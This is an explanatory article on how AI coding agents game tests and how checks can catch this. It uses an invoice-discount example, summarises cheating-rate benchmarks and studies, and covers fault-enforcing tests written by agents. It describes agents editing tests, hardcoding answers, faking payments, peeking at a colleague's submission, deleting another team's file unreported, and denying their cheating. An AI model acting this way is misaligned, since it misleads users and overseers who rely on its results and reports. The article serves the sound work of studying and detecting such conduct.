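# Checks that catch cheating in code written by AI agents

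## What counts as cheating in agent-written code, and what must a check do to catch it?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, change them and run commands. People use such agents to add features to software and fix bugs, and they mostly judge the result by running tests. A test is a short program that calls the code with a known input and compares the result with an expected one. Tests cover only some of what a program does, so code can pass them and still be wrong. An agent can also make them pass without doing the work. People therefore add other checks, some that run the code and some that only read it, hoping that work that only appears to succeed will fail at least one.

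### The agent's loop and its tests

The agent works in a loop. It starts with a request, such as adding a discount to an invoice program, and a copy of the program's files. The model writes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next action. After some edits the agent runs the tests, reads the failures, edits again, and stops when everything passes or time runs out. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly describe evaluations of agents as tool use in a feedback loop over many turns, and warn that agents can use the same tools to cheat.

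The specification is the statement of what the program should do, separate from any code or test. A test oracle determines the correct result for a test. It can be an expected value that somebody typed in, a rule, or a reference program. The agent can read or run visible tests while it works. It never sees held-out tests, which are used only to judge the finished code. The loop pushes the code towards passing the visible tests, and towards meeting the specification only as far as those tests represent it.

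Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success, such as passing tests, without doing what the measure is meant to ensure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for its results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes reward hacking as a problem in the design of training tasks, where a model can settle on a high-scoring solution that the developer never intended. Developers have encountered it when training models on coding tasks, and they also look for it in models they have released. The term now also covers what a finished agent does to a customer's code.

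### An invoice program and four bad versions of it

Take a small invoice program with a one-line specification: orders over $100 get 20% off. A $120 order therefore costs $96, and an order of exactly $100 still costs $100. In the programming language Python the rule takes four lines:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.80
    return total
```

The program then charges the customer's card through a payment service, and marks the invoice paid if the service confirms the charge. The agent can run three visible tests. One checks that a $120 order is charged at $96, another that a $50 order is charged at $50, and the last that a $120 order with a valid card ends as a paid invoice. No visible test uses an order of exactly $100 or a card that the bank declines.

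An agent could hand over any of four bad versions with all its tests passing. The stored-answer version returns $96 for a $120 order and charges full price for everything else, without ever computing a percentage. The edited-test version gives no discount, and the agent has changed the test's expected value from $96 to $120. The fake-payment version gets the discount right but replaces the payment service with a mock, a stand-in that returns preset answers. This mock always reports success, so invoices are marked as paid when no money has moved. The misreading version has one extra character in the code above, which makes it treat "over $100" as "$100 or more" and charge $80 for a $100 order.

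Here is what each version does with five orders, with wrong results in bold:

| Version | $120 | $50 | $150 | $100 | $120, card declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | $96 | $50 | $120 | $100 | unpaid |
| Stored answer | $96 | $50 | **$150** | $100 | unpaid |
| Edited test | **$120** | $50 | **$150** | $100 | unpaid |
| Fake payment | $96 | $50 | $120 | $100 | **paid** |
| Misreading | $96 | $50 | $120 | **$80** | unpaid |

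Rerunning the original $120 test exposes the edited-test version, and a $150 order exposes both that version and the stored answer. Among these orders, only the one for exactly $100 exposes the misreading and only the one with the declined card exposes the fake payment, so no single extra order would catch all four.

### Exploits, overfitting and honest mistakes

Editing a test so that it passes, without fixing the program, is the clearest case of a deliberate exploit.

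Overfitting, a term from statistics, describes code that fits the tested cases and little else. The stored answer is the extreme form, and an agent that writes one on purpose is also exploiting the tests. But an agent can also overfit code unintentionally. If it keeps adjusting the code until the $120 test passes, it might end up subtracting $24 from every order over $100. That gives the right $96 for the tested order but $126 for a $150 order, which is $6 too much.

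The misreading version is an honest mistake: the agent tried to follow the specification and got the boundary wrong.

These categories have unclear boundaries. Programmers often use mocks in tests for good reasons, and an agent without a password for the payment service might leave a mock in place to finish the rest, and tell the user. Editing a test can also be right. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheatBench* that inconsistent tests in an earlier benchmark can lead agents to repair the tests and disclose that they did. If the visible test had required $95 for a $120 order, an agent that corrected the figure to $96 and told the user would have done good work. The edit in the bad version is a cheat because the new figure contradicts the specification, and one can see that only by checking the specification.

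Researchers sort cheats into overlapping categories. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark built around agents hardcoding test cases and editing test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) adds skipped verification steps and answers that the agent infers from information near the task. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when the agent finds the solution in information that the realistic setting would not contain.

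That last kind differs from the others because a solution that the agent looked up may be correct. Looking it up ruins a measurement of the model's ability, but the owner of the invoice program can still use a correct discount rule that the agent found in an old copy of the code. A check on the program's behaviour will rightly pass that rule. Anyone who needs to know whether the agent worked alone has to look at the record of its actions.

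It is hard to estimate the share of each kind in ordinary use. On the benchmark SpecBench, deliberate exploits were rarer than features that fail to work together. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, labels 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering, compared with 43.4% as overeagerness. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them. Users can also report only what they notice, and successful cheats tend to go unnoticed, so the low share for tampering is weak evidence of how often it happens.

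### Why a check can ignore the agent's intention

A customer with a $100 order pays $80 under the version based on a misreading, whatever the agent intended. The fault is in the program's behaviour, and a check can find it by comparing that behaviour with the specification.

Intentions would be an unreliable basis for a verdict anyway. One of the agents that Phan and colleagues tested, running Claude Opus 5, had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the agent's abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it searched for a colleague's submission. It wrote that it should not look at or copy that work, then opened the file with its next command. A reviewer who read only the agent's reasoning up to that point would have cleared it.

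The reasoning can also mislead by justifying the cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes and took this as a sign that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models in British government tests often failed to admit that they had cheated, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

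Intention does matter when deciding what to do after a check fails. If the agent misread a boundary, the specification needs a clearer sentence, perhaps one that spells out the $100 case. Finding that the agent edited a test gives reviewers reason to go back through everything else it delivered.

### The standard for a check, and its two errors

A check is useful if it passes genuine solutions and fails false ones. A genuine solution does what the specification requires, whatever its internal design. A false solution passes the visible tests but violates the specification elsewhere, or passes only because somebody changed the tests.

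A check can therefore go wrong in two ways. A missed cheat is a false solution that the check accepts. The term also covers the honest misreading, if the $80 invoice passes. A false alarm is honest, correct work that the check rejects or flags. Reducing one error often increases the other. A rule that rejects any change to a test file stops the edited-test version, but it also raises a false alarm on the agent that corrected $95 to $96. It misses the stored answer, the fake payment and the misreading, because none of them changes a test file. A check that requires a function with a particular name would reject a correct invoice program that divides the work differently, and it would accept a stored answer in a function with the right name.

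Researchers who measure cheating also need a check, and it can make the same two errors. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and label the cheating. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheats they had already found by hand to estimate how many it missed. They treat their figures as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reports. This removes false alarms but can't find cases that were never flagged, and NIST warns that its tool may have missed some.

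### How often current models cheat

Published cheating rates for current models range from under 1% to nearly 80%, depending mostly on the model and the task.

The lowest figures come from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks. A run counts as a cheat if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times and averages the share of runs with a cheat over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In the results current in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. In one scenario, an agent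 that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The figures are rough because there are so few scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. A second run could easily change the order of the best few models, but not the distance between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

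CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in September 2026, reports much higher rates. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents and found overall rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The rate was 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 46% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Those two are older versions of the models that did so well on Gray Swan's list, so the difference between 47% and 0.8% reflects a change of model as well as a change of test. Three models appear in both sets of results. Claude Opus 5.5 goes from 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark to 11% on CheatBench, Grok 4.7 from 50.9% to 78%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 62.8% to 75%. CheatBench is harsher for all three, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.7. The rest of the gap for the OpenAI and Fable models could come from better behaviour in the newer versions, from the tests, or from both, and we can't tell which from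 the published figures.

Several features of CheatBench's design raise its cheating rates. Most of its environments contain a planted clue, such as a leftover log, that leads to a reference answer. In several, an agent cannot succeed honestly. One task asks for the number of pieces in a picture of a jigsaw, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number unrelated to the picture. In a drawing competition, every valid entry stays in sixth place. The agent does not know that honest work will fail, and its attempts are repeatedly rejected while a way to cheat is readily available. Judging by the build-file example, Gray Swan's scenarios look more like routine jobs in which a careful agent could stop and report a problem.

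CheatBench also leaves the rule against cheating mostly unstated. Its prompts mention a job interview or a tournament, and the agent must infer that it should do its own work. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts, the cheating rate fell from 47.4% to 2.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46.0% to 13.1% for Fable 5.1, but only from 74.9% to 58.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In most categories, reading even the first lines of the reference answer counts as cheating, even if the agent tells the user afterwards.

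A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. Phan and colleagues replaced one sentence in a chess task that another group had designed. The original sentence asked the agent to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by its own play. The new one asked it to show its ability against other players, and GPT-6 Astra's cheating dropped from 90% of games to 15%. Changing the harness can matter just as much. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. Ability also matters, because an agent has to find an opportunity to cheat before it can take it. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues and acted less often on the ones they found.

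The part of CheatBench most relevant to code is its software engineering category, where the results are quite different. Agents had to fix 20 real faults in existing projects, and they could access the project's history and GitHub, where the real fixes were available. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 5% of these tasks (one task), Grok 4.7 on 15%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. Three other agents cheated on half or more, with DeepSeek V4 Pro highest at 68%. This category's definition of cheating is too narrow for the invoice example. The judge looked only for agents that searched for the existing fix or tampered with the evaluation, and would not have flagged an agent that misread the boundary and charged $80.

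Two other measurements fall between these extremes. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. AISI's cybersecurity tests used 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the highest rate, 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and Axios reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Even the lowest of these rates doesn't justify dropping the checks. Gray Swan aims for a rate very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

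The rate of false solutions also affects which of a check's two errors a team should worry about first: false alarms if the rate is low, or missed cheats if it is high. Suppose a check catches 90% of false solutions and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If 0.8% of 1,000 solutions are false, the check flags about 7 of the 8 false solutions and about 20 genuine ones. Roughly three in four flags are then false alarms, and people may soon stop reading them. If 62.8% are false, the same check flags only about 7 genuine solutions, but it catches about 565 false ones and misses the other 63.

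## Why do tests written by the same agent confirm its own mistakes?

None of the invoice program's visible tests uses an order of exactly $100, so the misreading passes them all. More tests would help, and the cheapest way to get them is to ask the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the owner does this, and the agent adds a test for the boundary:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    if total >= 100:    # the specification requires total > 100
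        return total * 0.80
    return total

def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert amount_due(100) == 80
```

The new test uses the order that exposes the fault, but its expected value is wrong in the same way as the code. It is a fault-enforcing test, which passes on the faulty code and will fail once somebody corrects the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports 3.5 to 6.5 such tests for every test that reveals a fault.

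The agent could have arrived at $80 in three ways. It may have read "over $100" as "$100 or more" and used that reading for both the code and the test. It may have understood the sentence, mistyped the comparison, and worked out the expected value from its own code. Or it may have written a correct test that expected $100, watched it fail, and changed the figure to match the program's output. The finished files are identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Hiding the code from the test's author prevents copying from it but doesn't prevent the author from misreading the sentence.

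### One misreading, used twice

Suppose any author, human or model, misreads a requirement in the same way 10% of the time. If one author writes the code and another independently writes the test, both make the mistake in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If one author writes both and keeps the same reading, the code and test share the mistake in 10% of cases. That is an upper limit, because the author may reread the requirement while writing the test and notice the mistake.

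Most real pairs of authors will fall somewhere between. The phi coefficient, φ, measures how strongly their errors go together: it is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. When each author errs with probability p, the probability that both do is

P(both err) = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.10 this comes to 0.01 + 0.09φ, so a φ of 0.5 gives 5.5%. For 1,000 such requirements, each with a test that covers it, the expected numbers are:

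| φ | Both wrong (test confirms the fault) | Only the code wrong (test catches it) | Only the test wrong (false alarm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the drawback of independence. Two independent authors disagree on 180 of the 1,000 requirements, and the test is wrong in half of those cases. When a test fails, a person therefore has to go back to the specification to find out whether the code or the test is wrong. With a φ of 1 there are no disagreements, and all 100 faults get through.

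Authors who never communicate can still have a φ above zero because some requirements are harder than others. If half of the requirements are never misread and each author has a 20% chance of misreading each of the others, the average error rate is still 10%. But two authors share the error in 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 2% of cases, twice the 1% expected if all requirements were equally hard.

A well-known 1986 experiment tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, which runs several separately written versions of a critical program and takes the majority answer. Their estimates of its reliability assumed independent failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides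 from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have occurred on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), so they were roughly ten times as common as expected.

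About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. They had suspected beforehand that people working separately make the same mistakes, such as handling boundary conditions incorrectly, which is also what went wrong in the invoice program.

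The experiment used only one problem, and the programs were short, at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, the result held for coding agents too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. The main mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside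 a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues also calculated φ for pairs of programs. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once. Of these pairs, 87 had a φ of exactly 1, meaning that the two programs failed on the same inputs, and 50 had a φ of zero or below. An intermediate average can therefore combine pairs in which the second author is useless as a check with pairs in which it works well. And 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a second agent would often have exposed the first one's fault. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

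Models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among models that got a question wrong. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

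These percentages can't go directly into the formula for φ, because they cover only questions that the models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also often include one tempting wrong answer, which raises agreement. But "over $100" is similar, since it has only one tempting misreading.

### Faulty code in the conversation

An agent that understood the specification can still write the wrong test if it can see the code. A language model generates text from everything in its context (the conversation and files it is working from), which by then includes the faulty comparison. It can trace through the code, find that `amount_due(100)` returns 80, and use 80 as the expected value without going back to the specification.

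In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) injected faults into code from 24 Java projects. They found that LLM-generated assertions, the lines of a test that compare the actual result with the expected one, were more likely to follow what the code did than what it was meant to do. A misreading of the requirements could not explain this result, because the models had not written the faults. The four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, did better when the tests had meaningful names, which makes sense because a name such as `test_no_discount_at_exactly_100` restates part of the specification. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) likewise found more tests that validate a bug when the prompt contained the buggy code than when it contained the fixed code.

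*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied faults that models had made themselves. It used three collections of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140). Every task has a description, a correct reference program and a set of tests. Five models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, each wrote ten solutions per task from the description. The researchers kept the programs that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output, then dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests. From the remaining programs, they kept the one for each task that failed the fewest tests.

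The models then wrote tests under two arrangements. In the first, which imitates ordinary use of a coding agent, the conversation contained the task description, the faulty program as the model's own answer, and then a request for tests. In the second, the model started a new conversation and saw only the description. Models could repair tests that did not compile but could not rewrite tests that ran and failed, so any agreement between code and tests did not come from rewriting failed tests.

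Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference program give different results on its input. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference. In the misread invoice program, a $50 order does not trigger the fault. A $100 order does, but the test that expects $80 does not detect it. A test that expects $90 would not detect it either, because it would fail on both programs. Only a test that expects $100 detects the fault.

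Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

The researchers also put the description and the code together in a fresh prompt. Compared with the description alone, detection was on average 13.2 points lower with both and 15.1 points lower with only the code. Adding the description to the code therefore raised detection by only 1.9 points, a difference that was not significant for any model.

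Asking the models to be more careful did not help. Chain-of-thought prompts ask a model to reason step by step before it answers, and chain-of-verification prompts ask it to question its own draft and correct it. When the models could see the code, detection with either prompt was 13.4 points lower than when they saw only the description. A third method, in which the model first summarised the code, did slightly worse. Chain-of-verification prompts did produce more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with them, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but still detected fewer faults.

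Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, did not reveal the problem. It averaged between 95% and just over 99% for every model in both arrangements. In the invoice program, for example, a $120 order and a $50 order together run every line of `amount_due`, but neither exposes the fault at $100. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found only weak correlations between coverage and bug detection when models generated their tests from buggy code.

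The difference seems to come from the tests' expected values. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the assertions one by one, so this is an inference, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

The 25% and 14% figures don't estimate the share of all faults that such tests would catch, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much that matters in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They collected 73,785 faulty programs written by models and removed 43,272 (59%) because almost any test could reveal the fault. From the rest they kept the hardest for each task. Model-written tests chosen for high coverage triggered between 32% and 39% of these faults but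 detected only 1% to 2%, again because the expected values were wrong.

The comparison between 25% and 14% is fair despite the selection, since both sets of tests were run against the same faults, but the size of the gap is less certain. Picking one failure out of ten attempts probably over-represents occasional slips, which a model in a new conversation is less likely to repeat than a consistent misreading. If so, starting a new conversation would help less with the invoice program's misread boundary than the average suggests. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and most of the tasks are short and self-contained. In a large project, where the requirements are scattered and often unwritten, an agent might rely on the existing code even more.

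### Failing tests that the agent repairs or drops

Now suppose the agent has written the right test, which expects an order of $100 to cost $100. The test fails, with a message that the program returned 80. The agent's loop continues until every test passes. The agent can get there by correcting the comparison, which fixes the program, or by changing the expected value to 80 or deleting the test, which both leave the bug in place.

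Some tools for generating tests have this choice built in. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes one that discards every test that fails on its first run because, as in the table of disagreements above, without a test oracle it cannot distinguish a test that has found a bug from one with a wrong expected value. The tool in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) instead sends the error back to the model for correction until all tests pass or the attempts run out, on the assumption that the test is at fault. This is reasonable for regression tests, which are meant to detect later changes to code that already works. Wrong tests are also common enough to need some filter. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of the generated tests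 fail, probably mostly because of incorrect expected values.

When the code is wrong, the same filter removes the tests that would have shown it. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran three tools on 287 faulty student-written programs, then ran the resulting tests on correct solutions. CoverAgent, which discards failing tests, threw away 470 that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. CoverUp, which asks the model to repair failing tests, rejected 400 such tests. Of the test suites the tools kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one, compared with 4% for GitHub Copilot, which did not run its tests.

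That last comparison overstates the effect of filtering. A suite whose tests all pass on the faulty program cannot expose the fault, so each filtered suite could only accept the correct program too or wrongly reject it. Only 27 of Copilot's 287 suites passed on the faulty program, and 12 of those (44%) failed on the correct one. The discarded tests are better evidence of the effect, because the filtering tools had generated hundreds of tests that exposed the faults and then threw them out. Both tools used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model should write fewer wrong tests, but a rule that discards every failing test will still discard those that correctly expose a fault.

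### Stronger agents

Stronger agents also finish faulty work with passing tests. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three agents repair 200 reported faults in real projects, both with and without permission to run tests. Some repairs failed the official evaluation in both conditions. Where the agent had tested its edits in these cases, its tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100% for Codex with GPT-5.2, and 11% for an agent running the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These figures count a single pass at any point, and the tests could include ones that the project already had. Still, the stronger agents' failures were mostly not visible in their own test results, unlike the weaker agent's.

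In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 110 repair tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded every check it ran after its first edit. They reran each check on the original faulty code, the agent's version and the developers' fix. Of 2,548 comparable passing checks, 46% also passed on the original code, so those passes were no evidence that the agent had fixed anything. In 24% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a repair with only such checks to support it. Telling the agent when a check also passed on the faulty code made such submissions less common but did not detectably raise the share of successful repairs.

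Only 30 of the 2,548 checks, about 1%, passed on the original faulty code and failed on the developers' fix. That is much better than the smaller models' results would suggest, but a bug report had told the agent that the code was wrong. The agent in the invoice example has no such warning about its own code.

Xu and Wu found 1,377 checks that failed on the original code and passed on the agent's repair, and 27% of these rejected the developers' fix. Some of the checks that rejected it may depend on internal details of the agent's repair, such as the name of a new function, and others may contain the same mistake as the repair. A team that used these checks as acceptance tests would reject correct work. Xu and Wu didn't have the agents write tests without seeing the code, so their results don't show how much of the problem would remain if a strong model worked from the specification alone.

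## How can the tests be made independent of the code?

Before trusting a test such as the one that expects $80 for a $100 order, it helps to ask where its expected value came from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models wrote test oracles or acted as oracles themselves. It sorts the studies by "source of authority", meaning what somebody would point to when defending a pass or a fail. Two assertions that look identical can have different sources of authority if one rests on a written requirement and the other on a model's guess.

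### Sources of the expected answer

The review distinguishes seven sources. Applied to the invoice program, they give different answers for an order of exactly $100:

| Source | Expected charge | Mistakes it can share with the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current code | $80 | All of them |
| An earlier version of the program | $100, but only because it had no discount at all | Faults that the earlier version already had |
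| The model's general knowledge | $100 or $80, since both kinds of discount are common | Assumptions that the model also made while coding |
| A written specification | $100, or $80 if the reader misreads it | The misreading, and any mistake in the specification |
| Another program | $100, unless it has the same fault | Mistakes that the authors of both programs made |
| A person's judgement | $100 | A wrong belief that the person also passed on to the agent |
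| Crashes and malformed output | None, since $80 is a perfectly normal amount | Any wrong answer that looks normal |

A published standard counts as a specification, though no standard covers a shop's own discount. If the invoice program had to save its invoices in a standard file format, the rules of that format would determine the expected results independently of the agent, although a model could still misread those rules.

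The main source was a written specification in 35 of the 83 studies, the code or its existing tests in 17, the model's own knowledge in 17, a person in seven, another program in five and an earlier version in two. In just over half of the studies, the method could reach a verdict without a specification. These methods can be used on undocumented code, but when somebody disputes a result, there is little to check it against.

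Mughal and Bilal ranked the sources by argument, without measuring their error rates. They accept that a bad specification can be less reliable than a well-tested program. Error rates would be hard to extract from this literature, because most of the studies judged an oracle by its resemblance to a known correct one. Only 13 studies planted faults to see whether the oracle caught them.

### Five remedies and the $100 order

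The table below covers two of the ways the agent could have arrived at $80. It assumes that some test uses an order of exactly $100 and that the agent can't change that test afterwards, since changing it would undo any of these remedies.

| Remedy, from weakest to strongest | If the agent misread "over $100" | If the agent only mistyped the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same agent writes the tests before the code | Repeats the $80 | Exposes it |
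| The same model writes the tests in a new conversation, without the code | Repeats it if the model misreads the sentence again | Exposes it |
| A different model writes the tests, without the code | Repeats it if the second model misreads the sentence too | Exposes it |
| A person works out the charge for a $100 order | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| A person writes a specification that covers the $100 case and checks it | Exposes it, if the tests follow the specification | Exposes it |

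### Tests written first

An agent that writes its tests before the code can't copy expected values from the code. If it understands the discount rule but later mistypes the comparison, the test will fail. But if it misreads the rule, it will write a test that expects $80 and then write code that passes it.

Many programmers already work this way. In test-driven development (TDD), they write one failing test, add just enough code to make it pass, tidy up and repeat. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, a developer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes a small trial in which an agent did all of this by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built three programs from scratch, producing ten solutions with TDD and six without. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without being told which method had produced them, and it generally ranked the TDD ones slightly lower. The two groups' tests were about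 equally good at detecting small faults deliberately added to the code. TDD used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, though many of those were cheap re-reads of earlier text.

Sixteen solutions are too few to say which method is better, and a model judged them. The individual failures are more informative. One TDD solution added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required the wrong total. Other tests computed their expected answer by running the code they were checking, even though the agent had written the test first. Agents also skipped watching a test fail, or wrote so much code at once that the next test passed immediately. A failing test is evidence only if somebody checks why it failed, and nobody did that here. The developer has stopped telling agents to write tests first.

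Telling a weaker model to follow test-driven development can do harm. *TDAD* (2026) reports that this instruction raised a 30-billion-parameter model's rate of regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work, from 6.08% to 9.94%. The long instructions took up space the model needed for the project's code, and the agent attempted more ambitious changes across more files. A short prompt listing the existing tests most at risk counteracted both problems.

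### A new conversation without the code

Starting a new conversation removes the faulty code and the agent's conclusions about it. Konstantinou and colleagues saw detection rise from about 14% to 25% with this approach. However, it requires a description of the task, which much existing code lacks.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen tried to recover the description from the code. They took 318 methods (Java's name for functions) with real bugs from 17 open-source projects, along with the developers' fix for each. Eleven models from 2025 wrote tests for each method, once from the buggy code and once from the fixed code. Two of the models did this both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran every test on both versions and counted the fault-enforcing tests and their opposite, bug-finding tests, which fail only on the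 buggy version.

In their remedy, a model first reads the buggy code and writes a description of what the method is meant to do. The researchers then remove the code, and the model writes tests from the description. In a stronger version, the model looks for logical mistakes and missing safeguards before it writes the description. The average results were:

| What the model saw when writing tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Bug-finding tests |
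| --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and the generated description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Generated description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description written after a search for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

All the percentages are low because most tests never trigger the bug. The last row is a benchmark that no team can reach in practice, because a team with the fixed code would not need the tests.

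Adding the description beside the code changed almost nothing, as Konstantinou and colleagues also found for original task descriptions. Asking the model to search for mistakes while it could still see the code didn't help much either. Of the resulting tests, 3.85% were fault-enforcing and 3.06% found the bug. Removing the code without replacing it made the model guess, and only 57% of those tests passed on either version, compared with 81% of the tests written from a description.

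The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90, so more capable models were not safer. This may be partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation between the percentages was still 0.72.

The remedy did little harm on correct code, where the share of tests that failed rose from 37.5% to 39.0%. It also helped when the models revised failing tests over three rounds. Each model gained on average about 36 bug-finding tests and 18 fault-enforcing ones when given the description, compared with 18 and 32 when given the buggy code.

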